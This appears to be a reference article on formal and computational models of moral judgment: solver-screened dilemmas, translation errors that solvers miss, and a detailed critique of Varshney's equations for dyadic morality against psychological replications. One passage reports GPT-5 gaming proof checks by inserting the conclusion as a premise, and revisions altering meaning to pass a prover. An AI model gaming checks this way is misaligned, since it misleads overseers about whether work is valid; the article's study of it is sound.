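In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind used a solver only to prepare training data. They wanted to train a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, and they needed dilemmas with no easy compromise. A larger model extracted 185 candidates from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and encoded each one as a premise and two duties. The solver, Z3, then checked that the premise was compatible with each duty alone but not with both together, and 156 candidates passed.

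The solver had no role after that, so it did not check the small model's arguments or verdicts during training. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs, and these comparisons determined the reward.

Training made the model more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When people asked for advice about a conflict, the model sided with the person asking about as often as before (44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training).

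The solver probably contributed little to either change. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained a version on invented dilemmas, but Z3 had screened those too, so there is no unscreened run for comparison. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced flips even further, to 2.1%.

The screening itself was only as good as the encodings. The larger model's instructions included a sample encoding of a man who steals bread for a starving child:

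- Premise: the child is starving, there is no legal way to get food, and the bread is stolen.
- First duty: if the child is starving, the bread is stolen.
- Second duty: the bread is not stolen.

The premise already includes the theft, so it contradicts the second duty, and the sample fails the test it was supposed to illustrate. Deleting the theft from the premise fixes this. However, the repaired encoding would still pass even if the premise included a legal way to get food, because the first duty requires theft regardless. Z3 couldn't detect the obvious compromise in that story. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding and not the narrative. They add that the encoding can't express that one duty outweighs the other, which is often what resolving a dilemma depends on.

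### Errors that pass through the solver

A solver certifies only that its answer follows from the constraints, and it never sees the text they came from.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. A solver catches the first kind, such as a formula with a missing bracket. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists mistakes that can lead to a wrong answer, including invented premises and the use of "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated terms.

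A mistranslation can also leave the solver's answer unchanged. Take the earlier rule that permits skipping a queue when the benefit is greater than the burden, and suppose a language model writes "less than" by mistake. If someone asks the solver whether skipping is ever allowed, the answer is yes under both versions. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) assembled 950 translations of logic problems, of which 260 produced the same solver verdict as a reference translation without being logically equivalent to it. These figures describe a test set, not an error rate in normal use. But a check that relies only on the verdict cannot distinguish a correct translation from an incorrect one that produces the same verdict.

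Singh and colleagues also trained a language model to compare the original text with the translation. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, the model scores the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time. A check like this would be useful in a moral system, but it is a learned estimate, so the system as a whole would no longer have the certainty of a proof.

Asking a language model to revise until the prover accepts the result, as Logic-Explainer does, risks losing the original meaning in the translation into logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, and Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) later measured it on everyday sentences in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*. With one method of repeated revision, the prover accepted 99.7% of the translations, but only 66.3% were also faithful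 to the source, according to a language-model judge. Xu and colleagues also show that a revision can change the meaning of a correct translation to get it past the prover.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found something similar when they had language models translate a problem first and prove the answer in a second step. GPT-5 sometimes added premises during the proof, and in 59 of the 105 additions they analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two steps reveals added premises, but not mistranslations in the first step. Mistranslations also went undetected when the models translated and proved in a single step. DeepSeek-R1, for example, translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model checking for errors missed it. Mistranslation didn't cause every wrong answer, however. Of the 124 wrong answers from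 single-step work, 95 came from translations that the checker considered faithful.

Moral language adds another difficulty, because harm and intent are often open to interpretation. Munir and colleagues had human reviewers check 400 of GPT-5.1's readings. The reviewers accepted 81%, and in 7% GPT-5.1 had wrongly attributed something to the poster. If a commenter writes "your sister meant to humiliate you" and GPT-5.1 records the intent as the poster's, Z3 counts it against the poster, and the mistake counts for more when the comment is better reasoned. Singh and colleagues could identify such errors in logic problems because they had a reference translation for each one. For a disputed Reddit post, people who disagree about whether the poster did any harm would also disagree about the correct translation.

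## How is the theory of dyadic morality turned into equations, and are they consistent?

The theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologist Kurt Gray developed with several colleagues, holds that harm is something an observer perceives, and that people condemn an act to the extent that they perceive somebody deliberately hurting somebody vulnerable. A commenter and a language model can therefore disagree about whether anybody did any harm, and no solver can settle which of them is right. The theory treats such disagreements as central. Varshney's May 2026 paper writes the theory as equations that turn a language model's ratings of a story into a verdict. It offers no new evidence that the verdicts match people's answers, but checking whether the equations are consistent with each other takes only arithmetic.

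### The theory in words

Schein and Gray (2018) begin *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* with a man who "intentionally gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers immediately think the man did something immoral, even though "gish" isn't a word. Schein and Gray conclude that readers are therefore reacting to the structure of the event, in which an intentional agent seems to damage a vulnerable patient. The patient is whoever is on the receiving end, and the agent and patient together make up the dyad, or pair.

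People can't observe other minds directly, so their moral judgments depend on the minds they perceive. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) describes a survey in which people's views of minds varied along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Respondents saw adults as having plenty of both, animals mostly experience, God mostly agency, and the dead little of either. They tended to assign moral responsibility to those they saw as having agency and moral rights to those they saw as having experience.

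Schein and Gray predict that an act will seem worse the more agency its agent has, the more experience its patient has, and the clearer the causal link between them. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because toddlers have little agency and ants have little experience.

These three ingredients become the three factors in Varshney's central equation. Schein and Gray say that condemnation also depends, besides harm, on whether the act breaks a norm and whether it arouses negative feelings. Varshney gives neither a variable of its own.

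### From a story to a score

Varshney writes the theory as a structural causal model, a set of cause-and-effect equations like HERA's, except that his variables can vary by degree instead of being only yes or no.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | How intentional the agent seems |
| P | How vulnerable the patient seems |
| H | How strongly the act seems to cause harm |
| S | Suffering, the observable result of harm to the patient |
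| W | How wrong the act seems |

A, P and H each depend on outside influences, chiefly the observer's culture. Suffering depends on the harm and on the patient, but not on the agent's intentions. In its basic form, wrongness is the product A × P × H. The full version adds two adjustable numbers:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

The weight k is above 1 for acts that people find especially outrageous, such as breaking a sacred taboo, and below 1 for ordinary offences. The exponent α is meant to represent how readily a community becomes outraged.

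Suppose a landlord turns off an elderly tenant's heating in January to make him move out. On scales from 0 to 1, a language model might rate A at 0.9, P at 0.8 and H at 0.7. With k and α both set to 1, W is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The table shows how W changes with the story. All the ratings are invented.

| Story | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord turns off the elderly tenant's heating | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
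| The boiler breaks and the landlord hasn't noticed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| The tenant is a healthy 25-year-old | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| The landlord stops paying the gas company, which later cuts off the building | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Because the equation multiplies its factors, a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. This makes sense for an avalanche, which has no intentions, but causes a problem for a failed murder. If H measured only the damage done, an assassin who missed would score zero. Gray and colleagues argue that attempted harm still fits the theory, because people easily imagine what might have happened. H therefore has to include imagined harm. It should still be lower for a miss than for a hit, since Schein and Gray note that people punish attempted murder less than murder.

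The ratings also depend on the questions the language model is asked. Varshney suggests using questions from psychological surveys, such as how capable someone is of self-control, planning and intentional thought. But the landlord is just as capable of planning when the boiler breaks as when he turns off the heating. A model that answers the question literally would rate A at 0.9 in both stories, and the accident would score 0.50 too. Schein and Gray distinguish an agent's general capacities from the intention behind a particular act, and A has to measure the intention. Asking "How deliberately did he leave the tenant without heating?" would avoid the problem. Varshney also proposes prompting the model with different cultural personas, so that the ratings reflect a particular community.

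### What happens before the multiplication

Varshney first adjusts the inputs with several operators, each representing a habit of thought that psychologists have described, and finally multiplies the results.

Typecasting is the claimed tendency to see someone as an agent or a patient, but not strongly as both. Varshney writes it as A ∝ 1/P, so doubling P halves A.

Completion is the tendency to fill in a missing half of the pair, so people who see a culprit look for a victim, and vice versa. Gray and colleagues recount a case from medieval France in which people found a pig next to a dead child, put the pig on trial and hanged it.

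A further operator infers intention from outcomes, and works differently for good and bad ones. It is based on the side-effect effect, also called the Knobe effect after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which is the finding that people call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is bad than when it is good. In Varshney's version, an observer who sees suffering reasons backwards by Bayes' rule to a higher value of A. A counterfactual check then asks whether that intention was necessary. In causal notation this means computing what would follow from do(A = 0), an intervention that sets intention to zero and leaves the other equations alone. (Varshney uses the same intervention in his advice to AI developers, as a way to describe a good apology.)

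Other operators reduce large situations to two parties. If somebody pollutes a river that thousands of people use, the model merges the users into a single patient. It also merges a group of culprits into a single agent. When the culprit is a corporation, people look for one person to blame, usually the chief executive. If one person gets another to harm a third, the model treats the chain as two pairs and adds their wrongness, W₁ + W₂. But Varshney says people often ignore the middleman and blame the instigator directly.

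The tests below are this reference's own analysis, not published findings. They work out what the equations imply as written and check whether another interpretation would remove each fault.

### Typecasting makes two of the factors cancel

If A ∝ 1/P relates the agent's intention to the patient's vulnerability, then A equals some constant c divided by P, and A × P is always c. The equation for wrongness becomes

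W = k(c × H)^α,

which contains neither intention nor vulnerability. In the landlord's case, c would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Replacing the elderly tenant with the healthy one lowers P to 0.4, which forces A up to 1.8, well off the scale, and W stays at 0.50. The chief executive who hits a child and the toddler who squashes an ant would differ only in how clearly each caused harm. A theory about agents and patients would have lost both.

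*Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) suggests a repair. It proposes an inverse relation within one person, so that somebody who seems like an agent seems less like a patient, and the opposite relation between two people in a pair. A neutral person should therefore seem more capable of earning blame when paired with somebody very sensitive to pain, and more sensitive to pain when paired with a strong agent.

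Each person therefore needs two scores, a for agency and v for vulnerability. Typecasting relates a person's own two scores, and the verdict combines scores from different people:

W = k(a of the agent × v of the patient × H)^α

Suppose the landlord has a = 0.9 and v = 0.2, while the tenant has a = 0.3 and v = 0.8. Turning off the heating still scores 0.50. If the tenant retaliates by locking the landlord out in the cold, with H again at 0.7, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.04. Typecasting now produces a difference that the theory predicts, since Gray and colleagues say that victims tend to escape blame and that people are more willing to see villains hurt.

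Even within one person, though, 1/P is too strong. The survey respondents scored adults high on both agency and experience, and the dead low on both. An inverse proportion would give infinite agency to a corpse with no vulnerability, and to a corporation, whose vulnerability Varshney puts at effectively zero. A gentler formula, such as a = 0.9 − 0.5v, would express that agency tends to fall as vulnerability rises, without producing infinities. It would need to apply only when people are judging somebody's moral role, since Gray and Wegner regard the two qualities as separable in general. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* casts doubt on even this limited relation, reporting that people deny agency to those who do harm instead of typecasting them as agents.

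The gentler, straight-line formula also helps with typecasting sensitivity, which Varshney defines as the derivative dA/dP, the rate at which A changes as P grows. He treats sensitivity as a trait of a community, high where a little extra vulnerability quickly turns an agent into a victim in people's eyes. But if A = c/P, the derivative is −c/P², which depends on P. With c at 0.32, it is −0.5 when P is 0.8 and −2 when P is 0.4, so one community would have many sensitivities. It is also always negative, so the most sensitive community would have the lowest value. In the straight-line formula, the derivative is −0.5 everywhere, and a designer could use its size, 0.5, as the sensitivity.

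### The exponent works backwards

Varshney says that an exponent below 1 represents numbness to outrage and one above 1 represents vigilance, where even minor events cause strong outrage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the exponent has the opposite effect, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller and taking its square root makes it larger.

| A × P × H | W if α = 0.5 | W if α = 1 | W if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
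| 0.10 (a minor offence) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 (the landlord) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 (a grave crime) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With α at 2, the supposedly vigilant community barely notices the minor offence, while the supposedly numb one finds it about a third as bad as the grave crime.

A different rating scale removes only part of the problem. If people rated each factor from 1 to 7, the product would run from 1 to 343, and squaring it would never lower the score. But squaring would still shrink minor offences relative to the worst ones. An offence rated 2 on all three factors would go from 8, which is 2.3% of the maximum, to 64, which is 0.05% of the new maximum. To raise minor events' scores relative to the worst ones, α has to be below 1 on either scale.

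The easiest repair is to swap the two descriptions, so that a low α means vigilance. A designer who prefers high numbers for vigilant communities could use 1/α as the exponent instead. Without either change, a program would make the communities meant to be the most easily outraged judge small wrongs leniently. If α were estimated from human judgments, the data would determine its value, and the published descriptions would cause errors only if somebody set α by hand or used them to interpret the result.

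### Suffering provides no evidence of intent

Bayes' rule revises the probability of intent by comparing how likely the observed suffering would be with and without it. Suppose an observer knows only that the tenant's heating went off and that he fell ill. Before hearing about the illness, the observer puts the chance that the landlord meant harm at 0.3. In Varshney's basic model, suffering doesn't depend on intention, so its probability is the same either way, say 0.6. The revised probability of intent is

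(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.3.

The observer has learned nothing about the landlord, however badly the tenant suffers.

Adding typecasting makes matters worse. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and A = 0.32/P, so that A is 0.8 or 0.4. Before we observe any suffering, the expected value of A is 0.6. If severe suffering has a probability of 0.3 for the less vulnerable patient and 0.9 for the more vulnerable one, observing it raises the probability of high vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.75. The expected value of A then falls to 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.5. More suffering now implies less intent, although the operator is meant to make it imply more.

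The same problem arises when an observer starts from the verdict. If W is fixed at 0.5, with k and α at 1, then A must equal 0.5 / (P × H), so the greater the harm and the vulnerability, the less intention is needed to account for the wrongness.

The missing piece is a causal arrow from intention to harm. People who mean harm generally do more of it than people who don't. Suppose the heating would go off and make the tenant ill with a probability of 0.9 if the landlord meant harm and 0.3 if he didn't. The revised probability is then

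(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56.

If the program uses this probability as A, wrongness rises from 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.17 to 0.56 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.32. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model of trolley judgments already has such a connection, because an agent's desires determine the choice, which determines who is hurt.

The arrow also lets the counterfactual check distinguish stories in which the intention affected the chance of harm from stories in which it didn't. Without the arrow, setting intention to zero leaves the suffering unchanged, so the check would always give the same result, that the intention made no difference to the victim. Checking wrongness instead doesn't help, because setting A to zero makes W zero in every story, so the intention always turns out to be necessary. With the arrow, removing the landlord's intention lowers the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.3. In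 a story where the boiler was certain to fail anyway, removing the intention would not change the chance of harm.

None of this yet produces the side-effect effect, in which people infer intent more readily from bad outcomes than from good ones. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning treats both alike. If the landlord's actions happen to make the flat warmer, an observer who thinks well-meaning landlords are three times as likely to bring this about should infer a good intention just as strongly. To produce the effect, the modeller has to enter different probabilities for good outcomes, such as 0.5 with the intention and 0.4 without it, which raise the probability of intent only from 0.3 to 0.35. The model would then reproduce the effect because the modeller had put it in, much as HERA forbids pushing the man because its modellers gave pushing a value of −1. Those probabilities could still be useful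 if they were estimated from one set of stories and predicted people's answers to another.

The order of the steps also matters. Varshney applies both the typecasting constraint and the inference before the final multiplication. If typecasting comes last and sets A to c/P, it overwrites the inferred value. With c at 0.32 and P at 0.8, A is 0.4 whether the evidence suggested malice or a faulty boiler. Separate scores for each person also prevent this, because the tenant's vulnerability then no longer determines the landlord's intention.

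### Completion needs something to start it

Some acts have no obvious victim. Gray and colleagues discuss burning a flag, and they expect people who think it immoral to perceive harm in it. But if the observer initially sees nobody who could suffer, P is 0, so W is 0 and the act doesn't yet seem wrong. The observer then has no reason to look for a victim. Completion requires a judgment that the act is wrong, which the equation can produce only after completion.

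Schein and Gray's theory isn't stuck in this way, because people can learn that an act is wrong without first seeing any harm in it. A child may simply hear it from a parent. Breaking a norm and feeling bad about it also contribute to condemnation on their account. These are the ingredients that Varshney's product lacks, and putting them back as a starting term, N, gives completion something to work on:

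W = N + A × P × H

Suppose a flag-burner has A = 0.9 and H = 0.5, and the vulnerability an observer perceives in each round equals the wrongness from the round before. An observer who starts with N = 0.3 and sees no victim in the act rates its wrongness, W, at 0.3. This judgment leads the observer to perceive some vulnerability, perhaps in grieving veterans, and W rises to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44. W reaches 0.50 and then 0.52 in the next two rounds, and eventually settles at 0.3 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.55.

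Another observer who starts at 0.05 settles at about 0.09. The gap between the two has grown from 0.25 to 0.45, although both follow the same rule. Schein and Gray call this kind of feedback cycle the "dyadic loop" and use it to explain why people's moral views polarise. So, at least in this toy version, the repaired equation reproduces a claim of the theory that the published product can't.

A loop in a causal model needs care because, if wrongness and perceived vulnerability depend on each other, the two equations may have no solution, or more than one. Numbering the rounds avoids this circularity, since each value then depends only on earlier ones. The example settles because A × H is 0.45, which is below 1. If perceived vulnerability rose three times as fast as wrongness, the multiplier would be 1.35, and each round would add more than the last until P hit the top of its scale. Mild disapproval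 of flag-burning would then turn into the strongest possible condemnation, which doesn't happen to everyone who mildly disapproves.

### Merging people into groups

Varshney uses merging to explain the bystander effect, in which each person in a crowd feels less responsible for acting. The model divides the group's agency by the number of members, so each member's share approaches zero as the crowd grows. But he also says that people merge a group that seems cohesive, like an army or a cult, more readily than a random crowd. Bystanders in the street are usually strangers, so the model predicts little dilution of agency where the bystander effect is supposed to occur, and the most in a group like an army.

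A designer could separate the two ideas by using merging to determine whether people see one culprit or many, and dividing responsibility only when they see many. People would then direct their outrage at a cohesive army as a single agent, but would assign each person in a crowd of strangers only a share of the responsibility.

Chains of command have a related problem. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed a drug company less for raising the price of an important drug when it acted through another company. Suppose a direct price rise scores 0.50. If the second company acts just as deliberately towards the same patients, it also scores 0.50, and adding anything for the first company can only raise the total. Ignoring the second company gives 0.50 again, because the indirect act then counts as a direct one. Neither method reproduces the reduced blame. Schein and Gray attribute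 the result to less obvious causation and intention, so the solution is to score the first company separately, with a lower H. Reducing H from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers its score to 0.29.

The most consequential question of this kind is how the equation treats victims merged into a group, because public decisions often affect thousands of people. Varshney wants to explain compassion fade, in which people feel less outrage as the number of victims grows. He keeps the group's total vulnerability constant and divides it among the members. With a total of 0.8, each of 1,000 poisoned villagers has a vulnerability of 0.0008. But the equation treats the whole group as the patient, and the group's vulnerability is still 0.8. If A is 0.9 and H is 0.7, poisoning the village scores 0.50, the same as poisoning one person with a vulnerability of 0.8. The equation therefore predicts that outrage stays constant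 as the number of victims grows, rather than declining.

Using each individual's share instead would make concern decline much too fast. Poisoning two people would seem half as bad as poisoning one, and poisoning 1,000 would seem a thousandth as bad.

A more plausible version lets the group's vulnerability fall slowly with its size, for example

P of the group = P of one person × n^(−γ),

where n is the number of victims and γ (gamma) sets the speed of the decline. If γ is 0, numbers make no difference, and if γ is 1, the decline is as steep as with individual shares. With γ at 0.1, wrongness falls from 0.50 for one victim to 0.47 for two and 0.25 for 1,000. A negative γ would mean that people find larger numbers worse, as one might hope.

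Scoring each victim's share separately and adding up the results can also produce a decline, without the new parameter. The total then scales with n^(1 − α). It stays constant if α is 1, falls by half for 1,000 victims if α is 1.1, and grows with the number of victims if α is below 1. But α already represents how easily a community becomes outraged. This repair would tie that trait to the treatment of numbers, so that with the corrected meaning of α, vigilant communities would care more about larger groups and numb ones would care less. The theory doesn't require this link. Asking people from several communities to judge the same poisoning with one, two and 1,000 victims would show whether it exists.

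## Do people judge the way the dyadic theory says?

Repairing the equations of dyadic morality makes them consistent, but people might still judge in some other way. Varshney leaves the evidence to Gray and his collaborators. Gray and Schein (2012) argue in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies* that people understand even unusual moral events through one template, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, and some parts have held up much better than others.

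### Seeing somebody as an agent or a patient

Gray and Wegner tested typecasting in a series of small studies of 30 to 112 people each. In one, 38 people imagined each of 14 targets, including the Dalai Lama, Hitler, an orphan and a network administrator, stepping on broken glass. The more blame or praise a target deserved, the less pain participants expected the target to feel (r = −0.67). The correlation barely changed when the researchers left out the villains (−0.64) or the saints (−0.66).

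Other studies changed one thing about a person and tested whether people judged something else about that person differently. In one, two men, Michael and Jeffrey, walk out of a meeting to protest their company's plan to scrap its environmental policies. Jeffrey leads and Michael follows. Hot coffee later spills on both men. Participants expected Michael to feel more pain, by 0.84 points from the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In another study, people divided pain-causing pills between pairs of targets and gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to a teacher and a radiology technician. One participant reasoned that somebody with the Dalai Lama's record could probably cope with the pain. This choice may reflect a belief about monks and nuns, who are known for putting up with discomfort, rather than about moral agents in general.

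One comparison conflicts with Varshney's rule that A is inversely proportional to P. Jeffrey persuades Michael either to leave a restaurant without paying or to book particular flights for a business trip. Participants saw Jeffrey as the more intentional of the two by similar margins in both versions. They expected him to feel less pain from a fall in the restaurant version, but not in the flight version. Gray and Wegner conclude that typecasting depends on moral agency, not on agency in general. Varshney's A stands for intentionality, so his rule predicts the effect in both versions. The rule would need a variable for how much blame or praise Jeffrey deserves. The closest variable in the model is W, which the program calculates last.

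*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the first typecasting study with 8,002 people. In the scenario, either an adult knocks over a tray of glasses and a shard cuts a child, or a child knocks it over and a shard cuts an adult. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Finding | Original study | Replication |
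|---|---|---|
| The adult is more responsible than the child | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The adult acts more intentionally | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| The child feels more pain | 0.85 | 0.62 |

These effects are large and reliable, but they are weak evidence for typecasting. Adults really are more responsible than small children, and anybody who knows this would give the same answers without a dyadic template. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* uses typecasting to explain why people picture men as perpetrators and women as victims, but it allows that people may likewise be recognising real differences in who does harm and who suffers it.

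The studies that manipulated agency or vulnerability directly are better tests, and they need repeating. For Gray and Wegner's paper, an online atlas of replications lists only a replication of the study of adults and children. There are also signs that the other results are fragile. In one study, Jeffrey gets Michael fired by hiding cocaine in his desk, and both men later short-change a waitress. Gray and Wegner report that participants blamed Michael less for the short-changing. The average rating was only 0.24 points from the midpoint, and on the scale they describe, it would mean that participants blamed Michael more, so the scale presumably ran the other way in this study. Xiao planned a larger set of replications in *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* because the original samples were too small and the ratings relied on single questions.

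Adults probably seem more responsible than children almost everywhere, but the evidence doesn't show that the gap is equally large across cultures. The replication project as a whole tested 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and the responsibility effect was significant in 95% of the samples. Klein and colleagues found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures and others. But *A Problem in Theory and More* reports simulations in which a project designed this way would usually miss cultural differences. Many of the participants were also students. In another study from the same batch, undergraduates made up 4,599 of 8,000 participants.

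### Do villains seem more capable or less?

In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) object that Gray and Wegner measured agency mostly through blame, praise and intention. In earlier work on how people perceive minds, agency meant capacities such as planning and self-control, so Khamitov and colleagues asked about those instead. In their first study, 60 Americans read about John, who either mugs people at night, works in retail, or gives people food and shelter.

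Typecasting predicts that the mugger and the benefactor should both seem more agentic than the shop worker. Across six studies, harmful agents seemed *less* agentic than neutral or kind ones, whether they were people or corporations. The last study suggests that participants inferred the lower agency mainly from the behaviour, and that wanting the offender punished mattered less.

Both sets of findings can be right, because a mugger may seem short of self-control and still mug people on purpose. But a program's survey questions have to be about one or the other, and the ones Varshney suggests are about capacities like self-control. Suppose a language model answers them as Khamitov and colleagues' participants did and rates a habitual mugger at 0.5 and a shop worker at 0.8. If both commit the same mugging, with P at 0.8 and H at 0.7, the program would score the mugger's crime at 0.28 and the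 shop worker's at 0.45, which treats a history of violence as an excuse.

### Victims in harmless wrongs

Many people condemn acts that don't obviously hurt anybody, such as burning a flag in private or eating a pet that died in an accident. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, explains this by proposing that people have several separate moral concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An act can violate the last three without seeming to harm anyone.

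Gray, Schein and Ward replied in 2014 with five experiments in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. Participants saw victims in supposedly victimless wrongs. Thinking about such acts also brought harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. The researchers argue that this happens automatically, so people can't just be inventing the victims afterwards when asked for a reason.

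Critics can accept all these results and still argue that people judge an act wrong before they see harm in it. Someone who condemns an act out of disgust and then looks for a justification would also report a victim. The speed of people's responses rules out only a slow search for a justification. In completion, people are supposed to infer a victim from an act's wrongness, so evidence for it can't show that perceived harm made the act seem wrong in the first place. Schein and Gray accept that perceived harm and judgments of wrongness influence each other, which is why their theory has a feedback loop.

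This is a practical problem for anyone fitting the equation. As with the queue ratings, a rating of P given after the verdict may partly reflect that verdict, and almost any formula that uses P will then seem to predict W. A better experiment would vary the perceived harm before participants give a verdict. Some might learn that a flag-burning upset a veteran who saw it, and others that nobody ever found out. If the second group saw no victim at all and still condemned the act, the product couldn't explain why.

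Both theories can explain political disagreement. Klein and colleagues also repeated a 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek, in which conservatives gave more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. The difference was about half as large in the replication (d = 0.29 instead of 0.52). A foundations theorist would say that conservatives have more moral concerns, while Gray would say that conservatives see more harm in disloyalty and disrespect.

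Intention provides a sharper test. If people judge everything through one template, a lack of intent should excuse an impure act about as much as a harmful one. Liane Young, one of Gray's co-authors in 2012, and Rebecca Saxe reported in 2011 that a lack of intent excused harmful acts more than impure ones, such as incest between siblings who didn't know they were related. Tom Kupfer and colleagues later found no such difference. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) closely replicated Kupfer's study and found a small but significant difference.

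Much of that disagreement was about statistics. Researchers often treat the points on a rating scale as equally spaced, so moving from 1 to 2 counts the same as moving from 6 to 7. When the 2026 researchers reanalysed Kupfer's data with a model that uses only the order of the points, his null result became significant too. They take this as support for several moral systems rather than one. But the difference is small, so a single template may still predict the effect of intention fairly well in both domains.

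Joshua Rottman and Young reported in 2019 that people judged harms clearly worse when they were larger or more frequent, but that the amount mattered much less for impure acts. In Varshney's equation, H has the same exponent for every offence. If Rottman and Young are right, a program that judges desecration needs a lower exponent on H than one that judges assault.

### The chairman who didn't care

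In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. The chairman knows it will also harm the environment, and he doesn't care. 82% of these participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants read a version in which the programme helps the environment, and he again doesn't care. Only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally.

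The original comparison involved 78 people. Klein and colleagues repeated it with 7,982, who rated intention from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. This effect (d = 1.75) was the second-largest of the 28 in their project. Blame for the harm averaged 6.03 and praise for the help averaged 2.54, an even larger gap.

The side-effect effect is real, but Varshney's explanation of it is open to doubt. In his model, people treat suffering as evidence of a bad intention. But the chairman in the story has said what he wants, so people have little to infer. Varshney replies that people go on inferring intent even when they are told otherwise, but he doesn't explain why.

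His counterfactual check, which sets A to zero, also gives the same result for both versions. If A is the chairman's intention towards the environment, it is already zero in both, so the check changes nothing. If A is his intention to run the programme, setting it to zero cancels the programme in both, so the help depends on his intention as much as the harm does.

In 2021, Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German proposed a different definition, in which people say that somebody did something intentionally to the extent that it causally depended on how much the person wanted it to happen or not to happen. In their account, people judge this by imagining the chairman with a more normal attitude, in this case caring about the environment. A chairman who cared would have cancelled the harmful programme but still approved the helpful one, so the harm depended on the actual chairman's attitude and the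 help didn't. The asymmetry comes from which attitude people find normal, and they don't have to infer that the chairman secretly wanted to do damage.

Another of Knobe's cases favours explanations of this kind. People tended to say that a businessman intentionally broke a racial law in Nazi Germany as a side effect of making money, although most presumably thought breaking it was good. This result is hard to explain if people infer intent from suffering, but breaking any norm could make people imagine someone obeying it instead. A program could use Quillien and German's definition by replacing the agent's attitude with a normal one instead of setting it to zero, though someone would have to specify what is normal.

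The effect also has limits. A 2009 study with 44 participants reported that people who are easily disgusted were more likely to see a director as intentionally encouraging gay men to kiss than as intentionally encouraging couples in general to do so. The study interpreted this as a sign of hidden disapproval. In a replication with 7,117 people, the link almost vanished, and the average ratings of intention were nearly the same for both versions (3.48 and 3.51). Attitudes to homosexuality may have changed in the meantime, but the result still gives a designer no reason to raise A whenever a community is likely to disapprove.

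### Accidents and failed attempts

Varshney writes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. His product can get this wrong because it treats intention and harm alike. Suppose the victim's vulnerability is 0.8 in both cases. A gunman who misses might have A = 0.9 and H = 0.1, while a driver who carelessly kills somebody might have A = 0.1 and H = 0.9. Both cases score 0.072. Changing α can't make the scores differ, because it applies to the whole product.

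Giving each factor its own exponent is simpler than counting the harm that people imagine. With A² × P × H^0.5, the gunman scores 0.20 and the driver 0.01. Counting imagined harm would raise H for the gunman, perhaps to 0.7, and his score to 0.50. But people imagine that harm because they know what he was trying to do, so his intention would enter the calculation twice.

The right exponents depend on what the model is supposed to predict. In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman separately varied what an agent wanted, what the agent believed would happen, and what did happen. People's ratings of wrongness depended mostly on the agent's beliefs and desires. The actual harm had more influence on their ratings of blame and punishment. The exponent on harm should therefore be low in a model of wrongness and higher in a model of punishment. Varshney defines W as perceived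 wrongness but also uses it to explain outrage and responsibility.

People may also differ in how they judge accidents. To excuse one, they have to give weight to an innocent intention despite the victim's suffering. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* reports that people who felt more in control of their own actions judged accidental harm more severely, and that this link didn't appear for other kinds of scenario. The study was exploratory and needs a larger sample, but if the result holds, using a single exponent for a whole community would hide a difference between its members.

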